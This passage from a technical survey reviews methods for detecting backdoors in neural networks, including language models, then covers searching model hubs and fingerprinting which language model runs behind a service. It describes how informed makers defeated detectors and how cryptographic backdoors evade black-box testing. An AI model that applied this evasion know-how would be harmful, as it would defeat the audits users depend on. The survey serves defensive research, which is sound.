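where x is the original input, t is the trigger pattern, the mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. If a pixel inside the mask has a value of 0.2 and the trigger's value there is 1, an opaque trigger (α = 0) changes the pixel to 1, while a faint one with α = 0.8 changes it only to 0.36. The program draws the mask, pattern, transparency and target label at random for each backdoored training network.

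Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks for each task and optimised ten queries together with the detector, much as Oh and colleagues had done. The defender had only 2% as much data as the full training set, so the defender's own networks were poor. On CIFAR-10 they reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean versions of the networks under test. The detector's average AUC was 0.97 over nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. Preparing the detector for MNIST took about 14 hours, and checking a network then took under three milliseconds.

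MNTD also detected several kinds of backdoor that were absent from its training. Its AUC was at least 0.98 on all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so that a 3 is classified as a 4. The AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on networks with an unfamiliar architecture, although Xu and colleagues trained the detector on far fewer networks in that experiment. A version trained only on clean networks did no better than guessing on two of the nine tests, so the detector seems to need examples of backdoors.

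### When the maker knows the detector

None of the networks discussed so far was trained to evade the specific detector used on it. Kolouri et al. and Xu et al. both tested what happens when the network's maker has the optimised inputs and the detector's weights and uses them during training, and both detectors failed. Xu et al. report that the backdoored networks could always evade plain MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

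MNTD-robust keeps part of the detector unpredictable. The classifier that processes the responses has random weights, which stay fixed while training adjusts only the queries. The tester can draw new weights for each batch of networks, so a network's maker can't know them in advance. In the test, the maker knew the whole procedure and practised against a detector with different random weights.

| Task and type of trigger | MNTD | MNTD-robust | MNTD-robust, informed maker |
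|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Speech commands, patch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Speech commands, blended | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity use, patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, added words | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

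An average of 0.89 against an informed maker is a strong result, but the test covered only one kind of informed maker, and the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence.

Even a detector with the higher scores would be hard to use on a public hub. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would catch 95 of the 100 backdoors and flag 4,995 clean models. Only about one in 54 flagged models would have a backdoor, so someone would need a second, more informative test to identify which ones do.

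### Reconstructing the trigger

A reconstructed trigger can serve as that second test, because the tester can add it to ordinary images and see how the network responds. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to image classifiers. The method tests one network at a time and needs that network's weights and some clean images, but no collection of other networks.

To make a clean classifier label every image as a 7, one normally has to change a lot of pixels. If the classifier has a backdoor that leads to 7, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that sends all inputs to a given label. With an opaque trigger, the formula from MNTD becomes x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t. This time the optimiser adjusts the mask and the pattern to minimise

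average error of f(x′) for the target label + λ·|m|,

where |m| is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets how heavily the size of the mask counts. During the search, mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust them. The program also adjusts λ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. It repeats the search for every label and then checks whether any mask is unusually small.

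Suppose a digit classifier has ten labels, and the smallest masks have sizes of 12, 48, 55, 60, 63, 67, 71, 76, 82 and 90. The median is 65. The distances from the median are 53, 17, 10, 5, 2, 2, 6, 11, 17 and 25, and their median is 10.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 15.6, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The smallest mask is 53 below the median, so its anomaly index is 53/15.6 = 3.4. Neural Cleanse flags a label if the index exceeds 2 and the mask is small, so it flags this one. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask would be only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier itself increases the standard deviation.

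Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored classifier had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The method was less precise about which label the backdoor led to. In a face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right label along with 23 wrong ones.

The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but didn't always look like the originals. For MNIST, the reconstructed mask had a size of 12 and was in the same corner as the original trigger, which had 16 pixels. For one face classifier, the original trigger was a square of size 3,481, but the reconstructed one had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. Such a trigger shows that a tiny change can control the classifier, even if it doesn't reveal which trigger the attacker would use.

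Neural Cleanse fails when its assumptions about the backdoor are wrong. In tests by Xu and colleagues, its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.97 on MNIST and speech commands but only 0.54 and 0.57 on CIFAR-10. It was close to 0.5 on all-to-all backdoors. These have no single target label, so no small mask sends every input to the same label. The method also assumes that most labels have no backdoor, since otherwise the median mask size would be small.

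Clean classifiers can also have small triggers, because they learn accidental associations like the one between bulldogs and beaches. A reconstructed trigger is therefore good evidence of a weakness but weaker evidence of sabotage.

### Showing the reconstruction to people

A person may be able to tell a suspicious pattern from a natural one if the picture is clear enough. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues built a benchmark of 12 planted backdoors of three types and tested how well different tools helped people discover them. Sixteen methods that highlight the important parts of existing images did poorly, even when given images that contained the triggers. Seven methods that synthesise new images did better, but Casper and colleagues still saw much room for improvement.

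A competition at the SaTML conference in 2024 used a single ResNet-50 with 16 backdoors, four of which the organisers kept secret. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley or a clownfish. Others were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, or ordinary objects, such as a fork. Each team submitted pictures of its reconstructed triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options.

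*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry, FEUD, which had the second-highest average score. FEUD first optimises a patch that raises the score of the target class. An image-to-text model then describes the patch, and an image generator uses the description to redraw it more realistically. The last two steps make the patch easier to recognise, but they can take it further from the actual trigger.

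On the 12 known backdoors, people recognised the clownfish 92% of the time, the sandwich 88% and the fork 85%, but the strawberry only 17% and the apple 3%. The four style triggers averaged 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight options. Most other entries also did badly on styles. FEUD was designed mainly for patches, so its poor results on styles are partly due to a mismatch between the method and the test.

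The competition tested whether people could recognise a trigger from a list of eight options, in a network they knew had one. An auditor has no such list and doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The network's maker could also alter it so that its synthesised images mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues showed for feature visualisation. These images are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected backdoor than for showing that a model has none.

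### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The most extensive tests come from TrojAI, a research programme, now ended, that the US intelligence agency IARPA launched in 2019. The US standards institute NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models and kept the test models private. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the testers ran. This prevented teams from tuning a detector to the models in the final test, though they could still tune it to the general style of each round.

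Reese and colleagues distinguish two main strategies for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is fast, but its performance fell as models grew. They call the other strategy, trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models.

Later methods addressed some of the weaknesses of Neural Cleanse. K-Arm keeps returning to the most promising labels instead of finishing the search for one label before starting the next. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods. Ex-Ray identifies natural triggers by comparing the hidden units that a suspected trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to ABS, an earlier scanner, raised overall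 accuracy by 17% to 41%.

Text is harder, because an optimiser can't change a word slightly. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method for text classifiers, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The optimiser can adjust these gradually until a few words stand out. PICCOLO then tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of those words, so it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and on two newer types of attack.

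Reese and colleagues also found that detectors could easily overfit. Changing the learning rate or number of epochs used to train the tested models strongly affected many detectors. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

The best reason to be cautious about the high scores is an experiment with less reliable backdoors. In one round on language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0. The testers then ran the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering the median AUC had fallen by less than 0.05. But even a backdoor that works one time in three could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

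### Searching for the output of a language model's backdoor

BAIT, the method that won both TrojAI rounds on language models, looks for the hidden output rather than the trigger. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size of an early language model's, there are about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers, but only 30,522 possible first tokens for the output.

The method relies on how language models learn to write. A model that has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence has also learned that each word of the sentence follows the one before. Suppose the sentence is "The eastern bridge is closed". A clean model that has just written "The eastern" may continue in many ways, depending on the prompt. In the backdoored model, "bridge" may have a high probability after almost any prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT works as follows:

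1. It takes a set of harmless prompts and adds the same token from the vocabulary to the end of each.
2. It averages the probabilities of the next token over all the prompts and keeps the most likely continuations.
3. It repeats this to extend the sequence, and drops sequences when the model seems too uncertain.
4. If one sequence keeps a high probability throughout, whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor.

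BAIT uses only the model's outputs, so the functionalist approach can succeed even when someone has tried to hide the behaviour. But BAIT depends on the backdoor having a fixed output, and a backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code would produce different text each time.

A newer scanner from Microsoft, Trigger in the Haystack, lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt, on the assumption that it will repeat poisoned examples it memorised in training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code. These are good results, but with only 13 clean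 models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's assumption on a different kind of backdoor, one triggered by text that discusses Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. When many different texts can trigger a backdoor, the model has no single trigger phrase to repeat.

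Access to the weights may make some of this searching unnecessary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. The researchers fixed the rule before testing it on new backdoors in two small language models, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 cases. A tester could then use that token as a probe input to confirm the finding. However, the method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. In eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in some of the places the method examined, but stronger signals elsewhere hid it. A better rule might therefore recover the trigger, though attackers could adapt to that rule too.

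### A limit from cryptography

Each detector so far has failed on some kind of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any machine learning model a backdoor that no efficient detector can find with black-box access.

The result depends on digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message so that others can check the signature but not forge it. This assumes that forgery, though possible in principle, would take far too long. For comparison, trying every 128-bit key at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. If the assumption holds, no choice of probe inputs can expose the backdoor in a feasible time, whether they are random, natural, optimised or interactive.

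Goldwasser and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the theorem of Sarangi and colleagues, because it covers only testers with realistic amounts of time. The theorem sets no limit on the time it takes to work out a network's function from its outputs.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that probe inputs will expose a hidden backdoor. It doesn't show that most backdoors are hard to find, or that public models contain any of this kind. It also assumes that the maker controls how the model is built, which gives them more power than someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data.

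### Replies to the impossibility result

Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that remain undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. However, they prove this stronger result only for specific algorithms that learn from random features. Whether it extends to the networks people use is a separate question.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more specific reply about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. Such an attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers. If this training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

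The copy is as accurate as the backdoor. If half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 2% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs, a classifier that the defender obtains in the same way has an expected error of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.5%. Kaneko also tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

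In practice, the defender needs some examples of triggers to start with. Kaneko acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the examples could come from red teaming or from investigations after an attack. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It doesn't contradict the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their backdoors don't enter the model through labels.

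Developers could also try to remove backdoors without first detecting them. TrojAI held rounds on this in its final year, and Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that it could be practical. They conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean. Xu and colleagues objected in 2019 that most models have no backdoor, so repairing all of them wastes computation and can reduce accuracy. This objection is weaker for a model that will control something dangerous, because some loss of accuracy may then be worth accepting.

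A defender can also monitor the hidden activations while the model is in use and wait for the attacker to supply the trigger. This avoids the search for a rare input, but gives up on checking the model in advance. TrojAI's testers trained linear probing classifiers on examples of each trigger to recognise active backdoors in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the classifiers had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the hidden output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the output could come later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites other work in which probing classifiers detected hidden behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, in some cases without any examples of the trigger.

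### A test with informed makers

Answering this question requires tests that are both blind and adversarial, and existing tests are only one or the other. TrojAI's tests were blind, but Reese and colleagues say that the programme explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent and didn't cover models with more than 7 billion parameters. In the papers that test detectors against informed attackers, the same people built the detector and tried to defeat it. They have an interest in the detector's success and limited time to think of ways around it.

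In a better test, independent teams would receive a finished detector, including its code, and have several months to try to build backdoored models that it misclassifies. A separate group would mix these with clean models and run the detector without knowing which were which. The clean models should have the same architecture and training settings as the backdoored ones, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising how the models were trained. *TokenScanner* includes this kind of control, with 120 clean models for each type of attack the control covers. Some of the backdoors should work only occasionally, and some should respond to a topic or tone instead of a fixed phrase.

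The number of clean models matters as much as the number of backdoors. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean models, the organisers would have to run it on 299 of them without a false alarm. They should also set a time limit for every detector and report results separately for testers who have only outputs, those who can see hidden activations, and those who have the weights. If only the testers with weights succeeded, customers of a closed model couldn't rule out a backdoor by querying it, however well they chose their inputs.

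## Can probe inputs find a suitable model in a public collection?

Most people who search a model hub want a model that does a particular job, such as recognising dogs, and would rather download one than train it. Hugging Face lets them search model names and documentation, and according to *ModelTables* (2025) it has added a search over summaries written by a language model. These tools depend on what developers write about their models, and many developers write nothing. Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, examined 1.2 million Hugging Face models and found that over 30% had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Another 28.9% had a card that was empty or held only an unfilled template. The remaining 40% had some text, but it may not mention what the model learned.

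Kahana and colleagues propose ProbeLog, which takes a word and looks for classifiers with a matching class, without using their documentation, training data or class names. ProbeLog only runs the models and records their outputs, although Kahana and colleagues describe this as a search "from weights".

### A description for each logit

1. The researchers draw 4,000 photographs at random from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and keep them in a fixed order.
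2. They run every classifier on every photograph. Each logit now has a list of 4,000 responses, which serves as its description.
3. They subtract the list's mean from each response and divide by its standard deviation, because logits in different classifiers have different scales.
4. To search for a word, they use CLIP to score how similar each photograph is to the word, and normalise these scores in the same way. The word now has a list that they can compare with those of the logits.
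5. They pick the k photographs that score highest for the word and ignore the rest. The distance between the word's list q and a logit's list r is √Σ(qᵢ − rᵢ)², summed over those k photographs. The logit with the smallest distance comes first in the results.

Suppose we have four photographs and two logits from different classifiers. One logit stands for "dog" and the other for "cat", but the search program isn't given these labels. Each table cell shows the original value, followed by the normalised one.

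| Photograph | Similarity to "dog" | Dog logit | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 0.30 → 1.00 | 8 → 0.90 | 12 → 1.39 |
| Dog in a park | 0.30 → 1.00 | 8 → 0.90 | 8 → 0.46 |
| Horse | 0.20 → −1.00 | 4 → −0.30 | 3 → −0.70 |
| Bus | 0.20 → −1.00 | 0 → −1.51 | 1 → −1.16 |

Over all four photographs, the distance from the word "dog" is 0.9 for the dog logit and 0.7 for the cat logit, so the search returns the wrong classifier. Over the two photographs most similar to "dog", the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the search returns the right one. The dog logit is farther away over all four photographs only because it responds more to horses than to buses, which is irrelevant to whether it recognises dogs. Kahana and colleagues suspect that a logit's responses are reliable mainly on photographs where its confidence is high.

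Giving each model a single description fails when models share only some of their classes. Suppose the classifier with the dog logit has one other class, "bus", whose normalised responses are −0.58 to each of the first three photographs and 1.73 to the last. The average of its two logits is only 0.16 on each dog photograph, which puts it at a distance of 1.2 from the word "dog". The cat logit is closer, so a search using this average would rank a classifier with no dog class above this one. Joining the two logits' responses end to end instead would make the description depend on the order of the classes, which is arbitrary.

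### Filling in responses that nobody computed

Running every model on thousands of photographs takes a lot of computation. Kahana and colleagues reduce this with collaborative probing, in which each model processes only its own random selection of the photographs. The responses go into a table with a row for each logit and a column for each photograph, and most cells are empty.

A program can estimate the missing responses because logits resemble one another. If one logit responds to three photographs with 2, 4 and 6, and another responds to the first two with 1 and 2, a reasonable guess for the third is 3. This guess assumes that both rows follow a single pattern. In general, the program allows several patterns by giving each logit i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each photograph j a list vⱼ. It chooses the lists to minimise

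Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)²,

where Xᵢⱼ is a response that a model actually computed and the sum leaves out the empty cells. The program holds one set of lists fixed while it adjusts the other, and alternates until the numbers settle. It then fills each empty cell with uᵢ·vⱼ. The same technique became famous for predicting film ratings in a competition run by Netflix.

With 8,000 photographs in the table, running each model on its own random 4% of them (320) gave search results as good as running every model on the same 15% (1,200). Kahana and colleagues summarise this as a threefold reduction. Random selections probably help because different search words depend on different photographs. A fixed set of 320 may include few dogs, whereas the completed table has at least an estimated response to every dog among the 8,000. The method needs a few hundred photographs per model before the estimates become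 useful.

### Results on two collections

Kahana and colleagues built two test collections. For the first, they trained 1,500 classifiers, each on between 15 and 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Most started from one of 49 pretrained models with a wide range of architectures. Together, the 1,500 classifiers have more than 85,000 logits for 1,000 classes. The second collection has 71 classifiers uploaded by Hugging Face users, with about 400 logits. The researchers matched the class names in this collection by hand, accepting "Siamese cat" for "cat", for example, but not "husky" for "golden retriever".

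The table shows how often the first result was correct, and for ProbeLog also how often at least one of the first five was. Some searches started from a word and others from an existing logit, as when someone has one dog classifier and wants another. The last two columns come from simplified versions of ProbeLog, one that compares responses to all the photographs and one that averages the logits of each model.

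| Search | ProbeLog, first result | ProbeLog, first five | All photographs | One description per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, among trained models | 43.8% | 68.0% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Word, among downloaded models | 34.0% | 53.7% | 22.6% | 17.8% |
| Downloaded logit, among trained models | 40.6% | 58.6% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| Trained logit, among downloaded models | 26.1% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
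| Trained logit, among other trained models | 72.8% | 92.6% | 59.9% | 0% |

Picking a logit at random from the trained collection would be right 0.1% of the time, so 43.8% is a large improvement. This comparison overstates the improvement a little, because a user needs the right model more than the right logit. The average classifier in that collection has 57 of the 1,000 classes, so a classifier picked at random would include the desired class about 6% of the time.

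The trained collection also makes the search easier than it would be for a rare class on a public hub, because each class has about 85 logits and ProbeLog succeeds if any of them ranks first. The downloaded collection is more realistic, and ProbeLog's lead over the version that uses all the photographs is smaller on it (34.0% against 22.6%). The averaged descriptions also do better on the downloaded models, probably because these models have only five or six classes on average, so each class makes up more of the averaged description.

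Among the trained models, starting from another trained model's logit (72.8%) works much better than starting from a word (43.8%), but starting from a downloaded logit (40.6%) does not. The responses therefore contain much information that the word search misses, at least when both classifiers learned from ImageNet photographs. A better match between CLIP's scores and real logits might recover some of it.

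These figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. In June 2026, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues published a revised version in a journal as *Zero-Shot Model Search via Text-to-Logit Matching*. It corrects for hubbing, where a few logits are close to almost every query and so keep appearing in the results. The correction adjusts each logit's distance from a word according to closely related concepts. For instance, a logit that is as close to "wolf" and "fox" as to "dog" is probably not a dog logit. The 2025 scores may not apply to the revised method. The revised paper also reports that models nearer the top of the results tend to be more accurate, which matters because a classifier can have a dog class and still be bad at recognising dogs.

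### Why ordinary photographs?

Kahana and colleagues drew photographs at random for their search method, although ProbeGen's learned inputs beat random ones at predicting accuracy. Photographs suit searching by word because CLIP has to judge how closely each input matches the word. CLIP can do this for a photograph of a dog, but its score for an optimised pattern that looks like static may mean very little.

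The accuracy of a word search depends heavily on the content of the images. The table shows how often the first result was correct with four kinds of image.

| Probe inputs | Among trained models | Among downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Dead Leaves (random shapes) | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| COCO photographs | 43.8% | 34.0% |
| Stable Diffusion images of named objects | 47.0% | 36.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 55.4% | 33.1% |

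Dead Leaves pictures are nearly useless here, although they were about as good as directly optimised inputs for ranking classifiers by accuracy on one of the ProbeGen benchmarks. Almost any image can be used to measure how confident a classifier is, but identifying a dog logit requires an image that looks at least a little like a dog. ImageNet photographs have a clear advantage only on models trained on ImageNet classes, so a general collection of images should work about as well for models from other sources.

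However, no collection of everyday photographs covers every concept. COCO has no medical images, for example, and Kahana and colleagues expect that searching for medical concepts would require more suitable inputs. A classifier of sounds or text would need a different kind of input and a model that relates those inputs to words.

Choosing the photographs more carefully may also reduce how many are needed. Doubling the set from 4,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy among the trained models only from 43.8% to 47.8%, which suggests that many of the photographs add little. Kahana and colleagues propose selecting a smaller, more varied set, or using a model's first few responses to choose the next photographs, which is a form of interactive probing.

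### Searching image generators

A search for image generators has to use the pictures they make, because a generator has no logit for "dog". In *Content-Based Search for Deep Generative Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) generate a large sample of images with each model, encode them with CLIP and store the average encoding. A search for "dog" then ranks the generators by the similarity between this average and CLIP's encoding of the word. For searches that start from a picture, another version also stores how much the encodings vary and estimates how likely each generator is to produce a similar one.

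Lu and colleagues collected 259 public generators. In tests on groups of 51 models, word searches ranked the right model first 77% of the time, or 81% after the researchers trained an adjustment to the encodings. Picture searches were right about 85% of the time and sketch searches 49%. The pictures came from the generators themselves, which makes the task easier than searching with one's own photograph. In a separate comparison, picture searches succeeded 89% of the time, against 45% for a search that compared the picture with a short written description of each model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that fuller descriptions might narrow this gap.

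An average works here because most of these generators produce only one kind of picture, although it fails for classifiers. Lu and colleagues leave models with several subjects to future work. Their method can also miss details such as direction. For example, when given a sketch of a horse facing left, it ranked general horse generators above one made for left-facing horses.

A more serious difficulty is that many generators are customised versions of Stable Diffusion that show what they have learned only when the prompt contains the right words. Lu and colleagues sampled such models with the prompt used in training, but an undocumented model may not come with that prompt. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, search for a prompt that reveals what the model learned. They want to help platforms find models with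 an undisclosed ability to imitate real people or produce other problematic images.

The method starts with the adapter, the small file of weight changes that customises the generator. If ΔW is the change to one weight matrix and z is the encoding of a word in the prompt, the adapter changes that layer's output by ΔWz. This change is largest when z points in certain directions, which can be calculated from ΔW. The program can therefore score a prompt by how closely its word encodings align with these directions, without generating any images. It improves a population of 48 prompts over 100 generations and repeats the search three times, scoring up to 14,400 prompts for each adapter. Generating ten images for each prompt would require 144,000 images.

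The program renders only a shortlist of prompts, each five times with the adapter and five times without it. It discards prompts for which the adapter makes the pictures less consistent. It then ranks the remaining prompts higher if their pictures resemble those from the other candidates but differ from the original generator's. For an adapter trained on the video game character Chun-Li, the top-ranked prompt contained the string "chunli".

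Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between the resulting images and reference images of the hidden subject, where 0 is a perfect match. Their method's average distance was 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also had no information about the subject, and 0.183 for a method that received example pictures of it. This is strong evidence that optimised inputs can help with undocumented models, but the method needs the weights as well as the outputs. A search engine could sample each model with the prompts this method finds, then apply the method of Lu and colleagues.

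Other methods search for adapters without running them, as ProbeX does when it matches a single layer to text. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) uses adapters' weights to find those with a similar artistic style, and does about as well as methods that compare images. *W2T* (2026) trains an encoder to predict the accuracy of language-model adapters from their weights, then uses the encoder to find adapters for a particular task.

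### What a full-scale trial would need

Later work covers other kinds of model, but not yet a whole repository. *Vision-Language Model Selection and Reuse for Downstream Adaptation* (2025) uses examples of common visual concepts to test 49 models that relate images to text, and stores the results as a label of each model's strengths. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) searches more than 2,000 language models. It gives all the models the same few questions, discards all but 100, and uses the remaining questions on those. This requires questions with known answers, and the elimination has to start again for each new task, whereas ProbeLog's stored responses can be reused for any number of searches.

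Kahana and colleagues say that they used small collections mainly because they lacked the resources to run a million models. The computation is large but feasible. A vision transformer of the usual size needs about 17 billion multiplications per image, so 4,000 photographs take about 7 seconds on a graphics card that performs 10 trillion per second. A million such models would take one card about 80 days, or less than a month with collaborative probing. Storing the responses is also manageable. The 1,500 trained models take up 400 gigabytes and their responses to 8,000 photographs take up 1.4, so the responses of a million models would take up just under a terabyte. Downloading the models, about 270 terabytes at the same average size, and getting each one to run might well be harder than the computation.

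The most important missing comparison is with ordinary text search. The 71 downloaded classifiers all had class names, since Kahana and colleagues needed them to score the results. Searching those names for "dog" might have worked better than ProbeLog. Probing is most useful for models whose class names are missing or uninformative, and nobody has measured how many of those it can find.

A trial should therefore include every image classifier on Hugging Face that will run. The organisers would choose several hundred common and rare search words in advance, including some from specialised subjects such as X-rays. For each word, they would compare the site's own search, a search of stored class names, ProbeLog, and a combination of all three. They would then test the top ten models from each method on newly collected, labelled photographs, because users need a model that recognises dogs, whatever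 its developer called the class. If the combination found good models that the text searches missed, the site would have reason to run every new upload on a standard set of photographs. If it rarely did, asking developers to fill in their class names would take less effort.

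## Can chosen prompts identify, score and audit language models?

The search methods in the previous section mostly used photographs, but a language model takes text, which it splits into tokens (words or parts of words). It then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers use chosen prompts to find out which model a company is running, to estimate how well a model would do on a long test, and to look for particular kinds of bad behaviour.

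Text probes are harder to optimise because an optimiser can't change a token slightly, a problem that also affects the search for backdoor triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, far too many to try. Gradients can still guide the search, because the network represents each token as a list of numbers. Suppose the list has only one number, the current token's number is 1, and the slope of the score we want to raise is 2. The slope predicts that a token at 1.5 would raise the score by 1 and a token at 0.7 would lower it by 0.6. These predictions may be wrong, because slopes are reliable only for small changes and a move from 1 to 1.5 isn't small. The optimiser therefore uses the slopes to make a shortlist, runs the network with each shortlisted token in the prompt, and keeps the best.

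Responses are also random. If one model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, a single answer hardly distinguishes them. With 100 answers from each, the difference is about three times its standard error. The randomness depends on a setting called the temperature. At a high temperature the program often picks unlikely tokens, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely one.

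Many models are available only through an interface that returns text. The user sees no gradients and often no probabilities. The provider may also have set an unusual temperature or added a system prompt, hidden instructions placed before the user's text.

### Which model is behind a service?

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that asking a model its name rarely identifies it, because few models can give their own names correctly and many have been trained on the output of other models. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, gave its name as GPT-3. A wrong answer can still help tell models apart, since Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi.

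A good identifying prompt should get different responses from different models, and similar responses from the same model when the system prompt or temperature changes. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidates, including questions about a model's training, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. They then used a greedy search to choose eight that worked well together. Some prompts that were weak individually were valuable in combination. A small neural network identifies the model from the eight responses.

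They trained this network on 42 models from 2023 and 2024, using 75 combinations of settings and system prompts for each. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time with new settings and system prompts, and about 90% of the time with only the first three prompts. Its accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

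In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested LLMmap on services with more elaborate system prompts, such as those of a medical or shopping assistant. The 12 target models were mostly small or inexpensive ones released between late 2024 and 2026. LLMmap's accuracy fell to 36.6%. One likely reason is that a strong system prompt changes how a model responds to a fixed question, so its responses no longer match those on file.

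AdaptPrint uses the service's own responses as new probe inputs:

1. A separate language model writes a question that suits the service, such as one about choosing a product for a shopping assistant.
2. The service and all the candidate models answer it.
3. Each candidate receives the first part of the service's answer and continues it from three different points. The program compares the continuations with what the service wrote.
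4. The separate model writes a follow-up question about the service's answer, and everyone answers that too.
5. The program adds up the similarities in meaning and wording, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

This is a form of interactive probing. Step 3 works because a long passage in the service's own style influences the next words more than a hidden system prompt does. This step also requires no further queries to the service.

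The table shows how often each method's first choice was right across 18 system prompts. In the first test, the methods chose from 27 candidates, and the reference responses came from models with one general system prompt. In the second test, they chose from only the 12 targets, and the older methods could also use reference responses collected under the other system prompts.

| Method | 27 candidates | 12 candidates |
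|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint (fixed programming questions) | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint, one question (average of three) | 61.6% | 75.3% |
| AdaptPrint, three questions | 80.6% | 87.0% |

The second test is fairer to LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues designed to learn from many system prompts. AdaptPrint still does better, but only with several questions. The AdaptPrint team ran the competing methods itself, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap.

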